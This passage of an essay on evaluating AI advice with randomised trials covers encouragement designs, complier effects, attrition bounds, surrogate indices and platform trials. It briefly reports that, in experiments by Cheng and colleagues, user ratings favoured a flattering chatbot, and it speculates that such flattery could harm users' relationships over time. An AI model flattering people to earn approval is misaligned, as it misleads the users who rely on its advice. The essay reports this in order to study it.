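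The measured difference between the groups shrinks when people in the comparison group also use AI advice. If AI advice raises an outcome by 0.10 SD and everyone in the advised group uses it, the difference will be 0.087 SD when 13% of the comparison group also use it, and 0.05 SD when half do. The smaller figure may be the right one for a company launching a new adviser, because its customers can use other chatbots too. It would be misleading only as an estimate of the effect of AI advice compared with no AI advice.

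This contamination isn't inevitable. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), students without access reported almost no AI use for a learning task, and access raised reported use by 61 percentage points. But deciding about a marriage can take months and matters far more than a task set by researchers, so evaluators of life advice should expect more of the comparison group to use AI.

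Forbidding AI can also distort who takes part in a trial and which tasks they submit. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial in which 57 software developers listed the tasks they planned to do and were randomly allowed or forbidden to use AI for each one. Some developers declined to join because they did not want to work without AI. Among those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason, and one developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI.

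The developers and tasks that AI helped most were therefore the most likely to be missing. Newly recruited developers were 4% faster with AI (the interval ran from 15% faster to 9% slower), but METR considers the data unreliable and thinks the true gain was probably larger. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour may also have discouraged some people from taking part. If a trial of life advice banned AI for six months, the people who rely on it most would probably refuse to join, and those who did join might save their hardest questions until it ended.

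Researchers need to know how much AI both groups use, including chatbots outside the trial. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends monitoring use and keeping the model version fixed throughout, but evaluators can't fix the version of a chatbot that people use on their own. If a much better free model comes out halfway through, the usual-use group will start getting better advice, which will change the comparison. Reporting results separately for people who joined before and after the release would show whether that mattered.

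### Randomising encouragement

In an encouragement design, everyone may use AI advice, and the researchers randomly choose whom to encourage to use it, for example with a reminder, a free subscription or a short lesson. The trial of Bob Emploi used this design.

The prompt changes the behaviour of only some people, so the evaluator has to scale up its effect:

effect of use = effect of the offer ÷ (take-up with the prompt − take-up without it)

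Suppose 80% of the people who get the prompt use AI advice, compared with 50% of those who don't, and the prompt raises average life satisfaction by 0.03 SD. Out of every 100 people, 50 would use AI advice anyway, 20 wouldn't use it even when prompted, and 30 use it only because of the prompt. If the whole gain comes from those 30 people using the advice, it raises their life satisfaction by an average of 0.03 ÷ 0.30, or 0.10 SD.

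The result applies only to those 30 people. Statisticians call them compliers, and EGAP's *10 Things You Need to Know About the Local Average Treatment Effect* explains how to estimate the effect on them. As AI use spreads, compliers will become a smaller and probably less typical group. Someone who needs a free subscription before trying a chatbot in 2026 may get less out of it than someone who has asked one for advice every week for years.

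The formula also assumes that the prompt affects people's lives only by getting them to use AI advice. If the prompt reminds people of a problem they had been avoiding, some may deal with it on their own. If this raises average satisfaction by 0.01 SD, the effect of the offer becomes 0.04 SD, and the formula gives 0.13 SD instead of 0.10. The estimate is also too high if the prompt makes existing users ask for advice more often and they benefit from it. A prompt that only makes the adviser easier to find is therefore better than an inspiring one.

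The formula also works only if the prompt doesn't lead anyone to use AI less. Suppose that, of every hundred people prompted, 35 start using AI and gain 0.10 SD each, while five existing users stop and lose 0.30 SD each. Take-up rises by 30 points, and the average gain across all hundred is 0.02 SD. The formula divides that gain by the rise in take-up and gives 0.07 SD, which is less than the benefit of using AI for either group.

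Take-up has to include use of any AI adviser. Suppose the 80% in the example all use the trial's own adviser, and the 50% use ChatGPT. An evaluator who counted only the use recorded in the trial's logs would compare take-up of 80% with zero and calculate an effect of 0.03 ÷ 0.80, or about 0.04 SD. This is the average effect of using the new adviser instead of whatever people would otherwise have used, which for most of them was ChatGPT. The 0.10 SD figure is the effect of moving from no AI advice to some, and it is valid only if the new adviser and ChatGPT are equally good.

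A hospital trial in China illustrates the formula. In *Directional AI Advice*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) randomly offered patients a chatbot before their appointments, in a month with over 10,000 outpatient visits. Only 17% of those offered it used it. The offer reduced the share of visits that ended in a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from 87%, and raised the share that included a diagnostic test by 2.7 points, from 23%. Dividing these changes by 0.17 gives a 27-point fall in prescriptions and a 16-point rise in tests among users.

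Those are large effects for a chat before an appointment, and the estimates are valid only if the offer had no effect on the other 83%. They don't show that patients were better off. Some of the missing prescriptions may have been unnecessary and others useful, and Chen and colleagues decline to say whether the overall change was good. Patients offered the chatbot were less satisfied with their visits and less inclined to follow their doctors' advice.

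The hospital trial also randomised doctors. Some saw both patients with access to the chatbot and patients without it, while others saw only patients without it. If seeing patients who had consulted the chatbot had changed doctors' habits, their other patients would have been affected too. Chen and colleagues found no sign of this, although it might have appeared if more patients had used the chatbot.

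### What taking AI away can show

An evaluator can randomise which daily AI users stop using it. Zhao and colleagues did this in an experiment published in November 2026. They recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and asked about half to give up AI assistants for fourteen days and the rest for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI web addresses and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from any device.

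Over the two weeks, loneliness fell by 0.10 SD more in the fourteen-day group than in the one-day group. The p-value implies a 95% interval of roughly 0.01 to 0.19. People in the fourteen-day group also saw others in person more often and felt better supported. Their emotional state, broader well-being and time spent working did not clearly change. Two weeks after the experiment ended, they were still less lonely, by 0.16 SD.

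In the one-day comparison group, 74% finished the last survey of the main study, compared with 86% in the fourteen-day group, perhaps because the longer abstinence came with an $80 bonus and the shorter one with $5.71. As a rough guide, the difference in loneliness would disappear if loneliness had fallen by about 0.4 SD more among the one-day participants who dropped out than among those who stayed. That would be a big gap, and Zhao and colleagues got similar results after adjusting for dropout. The extra $74 could also have reduced loneliness by paying for a few evenings out, regardless of any effect of AI.

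We can learn little from the experiment about whether AI gives good advice, because it took away every use of AI at once, including help with emails, recipes and work. Only 3.2% of the topics in participants' earlier conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection, although practical guidance was among the most common uses. The experiment also didn't measure the quality of anyone's decisions. For example, a woman who asks her brother instead of ChatGPT about her pension may feel closer to him but still choose the wrong pension.

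Withdrawing AI does help show whom people would have asked instead, which Anthropic could not learn from transcripts. When participants in the fourteen-day group described how their social lives had changed, 7.7% of the answers mentioned going to other people for help or interaction they would otherwise have sought from AI. That is probably a minimum, since the question was not specifically about advice.

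Taking AI away from people doesn't necessarily have the opposite effect of giving it to them. The Mexican women kept most of their improvement after they had largely stopped using their app, so taking it away late in the trial might have shown no effect even though the app had helped. People who agree to stop may also be those who value AI least. Zhao and colleagues accepted only people willing to give it up for $40 a week.

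Withholding only advice on personal decisions would isolate the effect of advice much better than blocking every AI service. For a few weeks, a chatbot could stop giving this advice to a randomly chosen group of volunteers and suggest that they talk to someone they trust instead. It would still help them with everything else, and it would have to respond to emergencies. Researchers could then compare the group's decisions, friendships and well-being with those of the other volunteers.

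### Randomising the adviser's style or a reminder

If a developer only wants to know how to improve its AI's advice, not whether that advice is better than none, it can give everyone an adviser and randomise which version they get. Few people will refuse to take part, and the comparison group has less reason to seek advice elsewhere.

The hospital trial suggests that a chatbot's caution would be a good thing to randomise. Its chatbot attached warnings to about 70% of its mentions of medicines in general and 88% of its mentions of antibiotics, but recommended diagnostic tests without reservation 94.5% of the time. Chen and colleagues think this caution, which they attribute to developers' fear of liability, explains why prescriptions fell and tests rose. The pattern fits their explanation, but the trial randomised access to the chatbot rather than its caution. Patients might have asked for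 fewer medicines after any long discussion of their symptoms. Giving some patients a chatbot that weighs the risks of tests as carefully as those of medicines would show whether the explanation is right.

An evaluator can also give everyone the same advice and randomise who gets a reminder to act on it. This could show whether following advice makes people feel better, which the British trial left open. Suppose 45% of people follow a chatbot's advice without a reminder and 60% follow it with one, and the reminder raises average well-being by 0.03 SD. Dividing 0.03 by the 0.15 increase in the share who follow the advice gives an average effect of 0.20 SD among people who acted because of the reminder. This assumes that the reminder affects well-being only by getting people to act. If it also makes people who still haven't acted feel guilty, the estimate will be too low.

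Whatever the evaluator varies, it is usually better to randomise people than individual questions. METR could randomise tasks because one piece of code often has little to do with the next. But advice about Marta's job also affects her money, sleep and marriage. If a trial helped her with one question and not the next, the evaluator could not tell which conversation had caused a change in her life.

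### Letting chance make the recommendation

When someone can't decide, researchers can randomise what to recommend. Levitt did this with a coin-toss website that drew about 165,000 visitors. Among the important decisions, the most common was whether to quit a job (2,186 tosses), followed by whether to end a relationship (1,686).

Visitors first estimated how likely they were to make the change. Those who were nearly certain either way were told that they seemed to have made up their mind, but they could still toss the coin. People who got "change" were asked to make the change within two months, and people who got "stay" were asked not to make it for at least two months. Two months later, about half of the "change" group had made the change, and 75% of the "stay" group had not.

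Levitt treated the coin as the prompt and, as in an encouragement design, divided its effect on happiness by its effect on behaviour. This estimate becomes unreliable when the prompt barely changes behaviour. Among people wondering whether to move house, the coin shifted behaviour by 0.4 percentage points at two months. Dividing by such a small number produced an estimated happiness gain of 56 points, with a standard error of 450, on a scale with a maximum of 10.

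Missing surveys are a more serious problem for his main result. Only 58% of people who did not name a friend to confirm their answers completed at least one follow-up survey, compared with 77% of those who named one. Another 3,655 people never received the six-month survey because the study ended first.

For important decisions, Levitt used friends' survey answers to identify who had obeyed the coin, then checked whether those people were more likely to have replied themselves. At six months, 75% of those who obeyed had replied, compared with 68% of those who didn't. He calculates that this difference may account for 25% to 30% of the coin's apparent influence on important decisions.

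The extra replies could bias Levitt's estimate of the benefit of change in either direction, as he acknowledges. If they came from typical people, his estimate of 2.15 points is a blend of the true effect and the plain gap of 1.01 points between people who changed and people who didn't, and separating the two would raise the estimate to about 2.6. But people who are especially keen to please a researcher may not be typical.

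The result would be more doubtful if happy people were more likely to reply after "change" and unhappy people after "stay". Levitt found no evidence of this for important decisions, but he could check only 478 people at six months. His standard errors are consistent with a difference in reply rates of up to about 15 percentage points in that direction. By a rough calculation, a 10-point difference would produce nearly half of the gain he measured. He did find this bias at six months for less important decisions.

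People might also have exaggerated how happy they were. Levitt had reports from both the person and a friend for 323 people at six months. Those who had made an important change rated themselves 1.34 points happier than those who had not, and the gap in their friends' ratings was 1.41 points. The friends' ratings could not confirm that the change was the reason, because the effect estimated from them using the coin toss had a standard error of nearly three points.

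The coin may also have affected happiness without changing what people did. Some participants may have felt relieved that the coin had settled the matter, and others may have felt bad about disobeying it. An AI recommendation could have the same effects.

In a press release, *Study finds people are more satisfied after quitting the status quo* (2020), Levitt recommends that people who can't decide choose change. In his article, he more fairly calls the results "merely suggestive". Of the 20 decisions he analysed separately, only quitting a job and ending a relationship had a statistically significant effect on happiness at six months, and about one such result would be expected by chance.

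The coin toss tested whether change is good for undecided people, not whether an adviser has good judgement. To test an AI's judgement, an evaluator could have it privately record which option it prefers, then randomise whether it recommends that option or the other one. If people told to take the AI's preferred option do better on average than those told to take the other, the AI is choosing better than a coin. This is acceptable only when both options are reasonable and the AI's preference is weak, and those are the cases where its judgement matters least. The AI should also tell people that it considers the choice close and that the recommendation was picked at random, so that they don't mistake it for the AI's opinion.

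### Consent, safety and unannounced tests

Participants should know that chance decides what they get, that they can leave at any time, and what data the researchers will collect. They don't have to know exactly what the researchers expect to find. Levitt's participants gave informed consent, but he made the study's purpose hard to guess so that it wouldn't influence their answers. He could explain the purpose afterwards, and hiding it put no one at extra risk.

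Randomising is fair when it is uncertain which group will do better. The evidence on AI advice for everyday problems is mixed enough to justify giving some people an adviser now and others later. It would not justify sending someone with severe depression to a chatbot in place of treatment that works. A recommendation whose average effect is uncertain may still be clearly wrong for a particular person, so a trial that randomises recommendations should exclude people in violent relationships, people with urgent symptoms and anyone else for whom one option is clearly dangerous.

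Leaving advice untested is an ethical problem too. *Specific barriers to the conduct of randomised clinical trials on medical devices* argues that researchers have obligations to future patients as well as current ones, and that it is unethical to use treatments widely without assessing them. Millions of people already get AI advice that nobody has tested against an alternative.

Every group needs the same protection in a crisis, including people on a waiting list and people assigned to chat about their hobbies. If someone mentions suicide or violence at home, the chatbot should stop following the experiment's script and direct them to immediate help, and a trained person should be available to follow up. Researchers who ask about suicidal thoughts in a survey should read the answers promptly, because three months later is too late to respond to an emergency. Since every group gets these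 safeguards, the trial measures the effect of adding advice to them, and the result may not apply to a service that lacks them.

Evaluators should write down before the trial what would make them stop it. Suppose each group has 500 people, and 35 in the comparison group have become seriously worse. By the usual 5% standard, the difference would not be significant until 53 people in the advised group had become seriously worse. A more cautious rule could trigger a review at 47, the threshold for a one-sided test at the 10% level. This would cause more false alarms, but a review does much less harm than leaving people with harmful advice. A suicide attempt or serious injury should trigger a review immediately, whatever the totals.

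Rules for stopping early because the advice seems to work should be stricter. If researchers check the results five times and stop as soon as a result is significant at the 5% level, advice that has no effect has about a 14% chance of appearing to work. An independent committee should review the interim results and decide whether to stop, because a developer has an interest in stopping while the results favour its product.

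Companies routinely show different versions of a product to different users without telling them. This does little harm when they are testing the colour of a button, but testing advice could change whether people see a doctor or leave a partner. If a company tested a new version on a million people seeking advice and it changed one decision in 200, the test would have altered 5,000 decisions by people who never agreed to take part.

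The company would also probably not see the consequences, because they happen outside the chat. It would see ratings and return visits, which favoured the flattering chatbot in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues.

If such tests were forbidden, a company could still give the new version to everybody at once, and there would be no comparison group to reveal any harm. It would be better for the company to recruit users who agree in advance to occasional tests of advice, and to have outsiders review the more consequential tests. The company should measure what happens to those users afterwards and publish the results even when the new version does worse. Minor changes in wording could go ahead with less formality, but changes meant to make advice more persuasive, more agreeable or harder to stop using should go through the full process.

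## Measuring effects that take years to appear

Even a well-designed trial can give the wrong answer if it ends too soon. Suppose an AI careers adviser persuades some people to leave their jobs and retrain. While they study, they earn £6,000 less than they otherwise would have. After that, they earn £2,500 a year more.

| Year after the advice | Effect on that year's earnings | Total so far |
|---|---|---|
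| 1 | −£6,000 | −£6,000 |
| 2 | +£2,500 | −£3,500 |
| 3 | +£2,500 | −£1,000 |
| 4 | +£2,500 | +£1,500 |
| 5 | +£2,500 | +£4,000 |

If one in ten people offered an AI adviser retrains, the offer might lower the whole group's average earnings by £600 in the first year and raise them by £250 in each later year. A trial that ended after one year would miss the gain, while a single survey in year two would miss the loss. The gain is also harder to detect because it is smaller. If earnings have a standard deviation of £15,000, a trial would need about 9,800 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the loss, but over 56,000 to detect the gain in any one later year.

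The earnings gain from Job Corps, a US training programme for disadvantaged people aged 16 to 24, took more than a year to appear. Most participants live at a training centre, for about eight months on average, and can't do much paid work in that time. *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection* (Lee, 2008) shows that applicants with access to the programme earned less than the comparison group for about the first 80 weeks. By the end of the fourth year, they earned about $27 a week more than the comparison group's average of about $200.

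Effects can also fade, as the profits of the mentored businesses in Kenya did. In the late 1980s, a trial in Riverside, California, tested GAIN, a programme that helped welfare recipients find work. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) reports that the programme raised employment by an average of 11.7 percentage points over the first year and a half, but only 6.4 points over the full nine years. Anyone who assumed that the early gain would last would have overestimated the total gain in employment by more than 80%.

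*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarises a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Most of them thought that effects rarely switch between positive and negative over time. In 200 tests at Netflix, the two-week and two-month results led to the same decision 95% of the time. But online platforms mostly test changes to rankings or notifications, and two months is a short time in a career.

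In one of the exceptions, which is more relevant to advice, Facebook weakened its filters against clickbait and other low-quality content for a random group of users. These users were more active after a month but less active after two years. A flattering adviser might similarly improve its users' relationships at first but harm them later, while advice to retrain could leave people worse off before it helps them.

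### Keeping the trial alive

Surveys lose more people as the years pass, so a long trial needs official records too. Researchers should ask for permission to use payroll, tax or credit records when people enrol, before randomly assigning them to groups. If researchers ask later, people who are grateful for the adviser may agree more often than others. The consent form should state which records the researchers will use, for how many years, who will see them and how to withdraw. Researchers also need to store the details that identify people in the records, since names and birth dates made it possible to link the 1991 mentoring trial to tax records.

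Records can mislead if the advice changes who appears in them. A plumber who becomes self-employed on an adviser's suggestion will disappear from payroll data, and a careless analysis would count his earnings as zero. Researchers could prevent that mistake by also getting permission to use self-assessment tax records.

For surveys, researchers should collect each participant's email address, phone number and postal address, and the names of two people who would know where the participant had moved. If 400 people still don't answer, the researchers can pick 100 of them at random, spend the remaining budget on finding those 100, and give each response they get four times the weight. This works much better than finding the 100 who are easiest to reach, because those people probably resemble the ones who have already answered.

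A long trial also needs some people who are never offered the adviser. If everyone on a waiting list gets the adviser after six months, a survey in year five can only compare people who got it earlier with people who got it later. The Job Corps evaluators avoided this problem by barring 5,977 eligible applicants from the programme for three years.

Suppose a trial offers an AI adviser to 1,000 people and asks another 1,000 to wait. After six months, the researchers could give it to a random 500 of those waiting and keep the other 500 as a long-term comparison group. The confidence interval for the five-year effect would be about 22% wider than if all 1,000 had gone without the adviser. Participants should know from the start that they might be in the long-term comparison group. People in that group could still use other chatbots, so the trial would compare the adviser with their usual AI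 use.

### When more people drop out of one group

Attrition is most obviously a problem when more people drop out of one group than the other. *Attrition rates typically aren't that different for the control group*, a Development Impact post by the World Bank economist David McKenzie, summarises a review of field experiments in 84 journal articles. Dropout rates differed between groups by under 2 percentage points in 64% of the experiments and by over 5 points in only 10%.

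In McKenzie's own evaluations, the gap did not grow with time, but it was larger for more valuable programmes, by about 3.4 points for one worth $10,000 than for one worth $100, perhaps because people resented missing out. In a Nigerian trial of $50,000 business grants, the gap was 9.5 points in the first survey, and extra effort to reach people reduced it in later ones. A free chatbot should cause less resentment, but paying participants can also create a gap, and may have done so in the experiment that paid people to give up AI.

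A comparison can be biased even when both groups lose the same share of their members. Suppose each group loses 20%, but the people missing from the advised group are busy in new jobs while those missing from the comparison group have given up looking for work. The survey would understate the benefit of the advice. Ghanem, Hirshleifer and Ortiz-Becerra (2022), in *Testing Attrition Bias in Field Experiments*, found no consensus among researchers on how to test for this kind of bias, and showed that the most common test does not, in general, establish whether a trial's comparison is valid.

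Lee developed a way to calculate how much unequal dropout could matter. Suppose 1,000 people are offered an adviser and 1,000 are not. A year later, 800 of the first group and 720 of the second answer a survey. If the offer made some people more willing to answer and nobody less willing, about 720 of the 800 would have answered either way, and the other 80 answered only because of the offer. The share to remove is:

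share to remove = (higher response rate − lower response rate) ÷ higher response rate = (80% − 72%) ÷ 80% = 10%

Nobody knows which 80 people to remove, so the evaluator tries both extremes. Removing the 80 most satisfied gives the lowest possible effect, and removing the 80 least satisfied gives the highest. In this invented example, the top 80 average 10 out of 10 for life satisfaction and the bottom 80 average 4.5.

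| People included | Number | Average satisfaction | Difference from comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison group | 720 | 7.00 | |
| Everyone offered the adviser who answered | 800 | 7.20 | +0.20 |
| The same, without the 80 most satisfied | 720 | 6.89 | −0.11 |
| The same, without the 80 least satisfied | 720 | 7.50 | +0.50 |

The effect on people who would answer whichever group they were in is therefore between −0.11 and +0.50 points, before allowing for sampling error. If 790 people in the comparison group had answered, the evaluator would have removed only ten people from the other group, and the range would have been roughly +0.16 to +0.25 points. Narrowing the range this much can be worth spending a lot to reach the last 70 people.

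Lee used these bounds to study the effect of Job Corps on hourly wages, which are missing for anyone without a job. In week 90, 54% of people had no recorded wage, but the range for the effect was still narrow, at 4.2% to 4.3%, because the share with a recorded wage was almost equal in the two groups. By the end of the fourth year, the range including sampling error was −3.7% to 11.2%. A method that made no assumption about whose wages were missing gave a range of −75% to 80%.

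The narrower range is valid only if the offer shifts everyone's chance of having a recorded outcome in the same direction. *Generalizing Trimming Bounds for Endogenously Missing Outcome Data Using Random Forests* (2023) reanalyses Job Corps and allows the programme to make work more likely for some kinds of people and less likely for others. The basic bounds then become much wider and include zero. AI advice could easily have effects in both directions, for example if grateful users answer more surveys and users with demanding new jobs answer fewer.

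*Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), which reports a field experiment on how people work with AI, shows how much the bounds can vary within one study. On one task, removing 23.7% of the comparison group's results put the effect on scores between −7.0 and −3.3, so the intervention still appeared harmful. On another, removing 29.3% put the effect between −1.6 and +1.9, so the intervention could have either lowered or raised scores.

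### Predicting late outcomes from early ones

If a decision can't wait five years, an evaluator can try to predict the five-year effect from early results. Doctors have long used surrogate outcomes this way, for example by predicting survival from a tumour's size. A single surrogate rarely captures everything a treatment does, so Athey, Chetty, Imbens and Kang combine several into a "surrogate index".

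The method needs an older dataset that records the same early measures as the trial, and also the late outcome. It doesn't need to record who got advice. The evaluator first uses the older data to fit an equation that predicts the late outcome from the early measures. For a careers adviser, it might be:

predicted earnings in year 5 = £8,000 + £6,000 × (1 if in work after a year, otherwise 0) + 0.5 × (earnings in year 1)

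The evaluator then uses the equation to predict year-five earnings for everyone in the trial, in both groups. The estimated long-term effect is the difference between the two averages:

estimated effect = average prediction with the offer − average prediction without it

If the offer raises employment after a year by 4 percentage points and first-year earnings by £300, the estimated effect is £6,000 × 0.04 + 0.5 × £300, or £390 a year. The equation can also include background traits, such as age and education, and doesn't have to be a simple sum.

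Random assignment makes the early comparison fair, but predicting the late outcome from it requires two more assumptions. The first, surrogacy, is that among people with the same early results and background, knowing who was offered advice doesn't help predict the late outcome. This fails if the advice also affects the late outcome in a way the early measures miss. *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data* (Bernard, Lee and Wang, 2023) explains that it also fails if something unmeasured, such as ambition, affects both the early and late results. The second assumption, comparability, is that the same early results predict the same late outcome in the trial as in the older data.

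Athey's team tested the method on GAIN by hiding the long-term results for Riverside and predicting them with data on 13,725 people from three other parts of California. With a year and a half of data on employment, earnings and welfare payments, the index predicted a nine-year employment effect of 6.1 percentage points, compared with 6.4 estimated from the actual long-term results. The standard error of the index estimate was also about 35% smaller, because the predictions leave out much of the random variation in people's later lives.

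This result is impressive, but the test was easier than a real forecast. The nine-year average includes the first year and a half, whose data the index already used. The researchers could also see how much early data was enough, which an evaluator at the time would not have known. The predicted gain was 1.1 points with three months of data and 4.2 points with nine.

With a year and a half of data, the surrogacy test found no clear problem, but the comparability assumption failed its test because people in Riverside had employment rates about 1.1 points lower than similar people elsewhere. This difference turned out not to matter much. But without the comparability assumption, the same data would have been consistent with any effect from −7.6 to +19.4 points, so the prediction depended heavily on that assumption.

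### How well the predictions hold up

Later tests have been less encouraging. *Estimating long term treatment effects without long term outcome data* (Bernard, 2020) tested the method on a Colombian programme that paid families to keep children in school. The method was good at predicting effects over five years but poor at predicting them over ten.

Bernard and colleagues then tested it on nine trials of programmes in developing countries, including cash grants, deworming and psychotherapy, with outcomes measured 5 to 20 years after treatment. On average, the index underestimated positive effects by 0.05 SD, probably because the early measures missed some of the programmes' effects and the prediction equations were imperfect. The researchers suggest treating the index as a reasonable lower bound. That may be right on average, but the Riverside index slightly overestimated the earnings effect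 when it used 18 quarters of data.

An error of 0.05 SD would be serious for AI advice. If an adviser's true effect were 0.07 SD, as in the first section's invented example, the estimate from the index might be only 0.02. But the index's standard errors were only 52% as large as those from the actual long-term outcomes, which is equivalent to having 3.7 times as many participants. By a rough calculation, the index would usually be closer to the true effect in a trial with fewer than about 580 people per group, while waiting for the actual outcomes would be better in a larger trial.

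Job Corps is a harder test than GAIN because the training lowers people's early earnings. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (Hung and Chen, 2026) randomly splits Job Corps participants into a "trial" and an "older dataset", which ensures that the two groups are comparable. It then predicts fourth-year results from earnings and employment in the second and third years.

| Outcome | Actual effect | Index estimate |
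|---|---|---|
| GAIN: employment over nine years | +6.4 points | +6.1 points |
| GAIN: earnings per quarter over nine years | +$249 | +$239 |
| Job Corps: earnings per week in year four | +$15.30 | +$7.05 |
| Job Corps: share of weeks employed in year four | +2.9 points | +0.8 points |

Hung and Chen think the index did not distinguish people whose early earnings were low because they were training from those who had trouble finding work. They corrected for this with two traits that might reflect ability: whether a person had a high-school equivalency certificate and whether English was their first language. The corrected estimate of $16.43 is much closer to the truth, but its 95% interval runs from about $1 to $32, so the close match could be partly luck.

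A short trial can also collect better early measures. Kawato (2026), in *What Should an Experiment Measure?*, considers older records with only a rough measure, such as the share of weeks someone worked. The trial should collect that measure and a more detailed one, such as a careful assessment of what the person could earn. The rough measure connects the trial to the records, and the detailed one helps correct for differences between people that the records don't capture. But this approach needs records of who got the treatment, and few long-running datasets show who used AI advice. In Kawato's Job Corps example, one of the method's assumptions failed. Without that assumption or a substitute, the data could not show whether the effect was positive or negative.

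Evaluators can't rely on statistical checks to catch a bad surrogate. *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (2026) deliberately used a useless surrogate in a job-training trial of 445 people. It chose earnings from before the training began, which the training could not have changed. The resulting estimate missed 92% of the true effect when long-term outcomes were known for a fifth of participants. A diagnostic test detected the problem in only 12% to 37% of attempts, depending on how many outcomes were known. In a small trial, evaluators have to choose surrogates by thinking through how the advice is supposed to work.

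The method does better in some commercial settings. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), predictions based on more than a month of data were indistinguishable from the effect on revenue over 18 months. Still, participants in the workshop that Sigerson and colleagues describe often preferred the simpler approach of measuring the early effect on the outcome they cared about. That works well when effects are steady, but in GAIN it would have been off by more than five points.

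### How AI advice can break the link

Suppose older data show that job seekers who got three interviews in their first two months were 10 percentage points more likely to have a lasting job two years later than those who got two. If an AI adviser that writes people's applications raises the average from two interviews to three, a prediction based on those data would be a 10-point gain. But in the older data, people usually got a third interview because they suited more of the jobs they applied for. If the AI gets people interviews for jobs they don't suit, most of those interviews won't lead to jobs, and the true gain might be 2 points. In the Edinburgh trial, job suggestions raised interviews by 44%, with no sign that more people found jobs.

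Athey and colleagues describe the same problem with clickbait. Clicks predict sales when an advert is informative, but not when it is clickbait. They address this by adding another measure, such as time spent on the seller's website. A careers trial could likewise record job offers, how well each job matches the person's skills, and whether the person is still in the job after three months. An adviser could still affect something that none of these measures capture.

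The index can also make good advice look bad. In the retraining example at the start of this section, earnings fall by £6,000 in the first year but are £2,500 higher in year five. With a coefficient of 0.5 on first-year earnings, the equation would predict a loss of £3,000 in year five, even before counting any effect on employment. Recording who is on a course, and which one, would help if the older data contain the same information.

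Comparability is an even bigger problem, because job searches have changed since the older data were collected. Anyone whose five-year outcome is known in 2026 began looking for work by 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Employers in 2021 may have taken a polished application as a sign of effort, but it is a much weaker sign now. Predicting two-year outcomes instead would let researchers use newer data, but it would miss later effects.

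People may also keep using the adviser after the early survey. If it helps them negotiate a pay rise in year three, their first-year results can't reflect that. Sigerson and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem for permanent changes to online services, because such changes continue to affect users after the experiment ends.

### When the model is gone before the results arrive

A company may replace an AI model several times before a five-year trial can measure how the first version affected people's lives. If participants always get the latest version, the trial can still measure the effect of access to a regularly updated adviser. That would help a government decide whether to provide one, but it wouldn't show which version helped.

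Researchers can keep the results useful by testing features that can outlast any one model. For example, an adviser could ask about someone's savings and family before recommending anything, set out the case against its recommendation, or check two weeks later whether the person had acted. Researchers can randomly assign these features and keep the instructions the same as the models change. They should check transcripts after each update, because a new model may follow the same instructions differently.

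Researchers can also add new models to a running trial. Medical researchers call this a platform trial. Several treatments share one comparison group, and researchers add or drop treatments over time. Researchers should compare people given a new model only with people who joined the comparison group while that model was available. Suppose half of the comparison group joined in a bad year for jobs and 50% of them found work, while the other half joined in a better year and 55% did. If a model introduced in the second year had no effect, 55% of the people given it would also find work. Comparing them with the whole comparison group, at 52.5%, would make the model seem to raise employment by 2.5 percentage points.

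Sharing one comparison group across several models reduces the number of participants needed, but that group should be larger than each model's group because every comparison depends on it. With four models, the most efficient design makes it twice as large.

Pooling results across versions can make the estimates more precise. Suppose three versions have estimated effects of 0.02, 0.08 and 0.14 SD, each with a standard error of 0.05. Only the last is statistically significant by itself. The average is 0.08, with a 95% interval of about 0.01 to 0.15 after allowing for real differences between versions. To estimate each version's own effect, the evaluator can move its result towards the average, keeping this fraction of the distance:

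fraction kept = variance between true effects ÷ (variance between true effects + variance due to chance)

The three estimates have a variance of 0.0036, and chance alone would produce about 0.0025. The remaining 0.0011, or about 0.3 of the total, reflects real differences between versions. Keeping that fraction of each estimate's distance from the average gives roughly 0.06, 0.08 and 0.10. These figures are rough, because three versions are too few to measure how much versions really differ. If each version is better than the last, the average is also a poor guide to the next one, and the evaluator should estimate the trend instead. The British trial found the same pattern with three different models, which makes pooling more reasonable for short conversations like those it tested.

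Results for retired models can also show whether early measures predict late ones. When the first version's five-year results arrive, the evaluator can compare them with what the index predicted from first-year data, then use the error to judge how accurate its predictions for the current version are likely to be. Sigerson and colleagues report broad agreement that even a few long experiments are valuable for this, but that an index works reliably only for changes similar to those it was checked on. A check based on advice about job applications might not apply to advice about marriages.

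With enough versions, an evaluator could check whether those with larger early effects also have larger late effects. If both estimates come from the same people, a group that was better off from the start by chance may look better at both times, which makes the early measure seem more predictive than it is. The evaluator can remove this bias by randomly splitting each version's trial in half and estimating the early effect from one half and the late effect from the other.

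Companies also tend to end their worst experiments early, so the long-term data come mostly from changes that looked promising. Researchers should therefore keep following people who used a version the company withdrew for giving bad advice, to learn whether poor early results predict lasting harm.

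## Estimating effects without a randomised trial

AI companies already hold records of millions of people who have asked for advice. One alternative to a long trial is to compare those people with others who never asked. As with people who quit their jobs, self-selection can bias this comparison, because whatever leads people to ask for advice may also affect how their lives go.

Even slight self-selection could make the comparison misleading. Suppose users are 0.3 SD more motivated than non-users, and each additional SD of motivation is associated with 0.25 SD more life satisfaction. Users would then be 0.075 SD more satisfied even if the advice did nothing, which is slightly more than the 0.07 SD effect in the first section's invented example. A larger sample would reduce random error but not this bias.

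### One programme, two answers

Jones, Molitor and Reif (2020), in *What Do Workplace Wellness Programs Do?*, analysed a programme at the University of Illinois with and without its randomised comparison group. The programme consisted of a health screening, an online questionnaire about habits, and classes on subjects such as weight management and tai chi. Of the 4,834 employees who joined the study, 3,300 were randomly assigned access to the programme, and the other 1,534 formed the comparison group. In the first year, 56% of those with access completed the screening and questionnaire.

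The researchers first compared the two random groups and used take-up to estimate the effect of participating. Then they ignored the comparison group, as if there had been no trial, and compared participants with non-participants among the 3,300. Both sets of estimates in the table adjust for background traits and past behaviour, which a machine-learning method selected from a long list.

| Outcome in the first year | Participants compared with non-participants | Effect of participating, from the trial |
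|---|---|---|
| Medical spending per month | −$104 | +$52 |
| Took part in a local running event | +2.4 points | −1.1 points |
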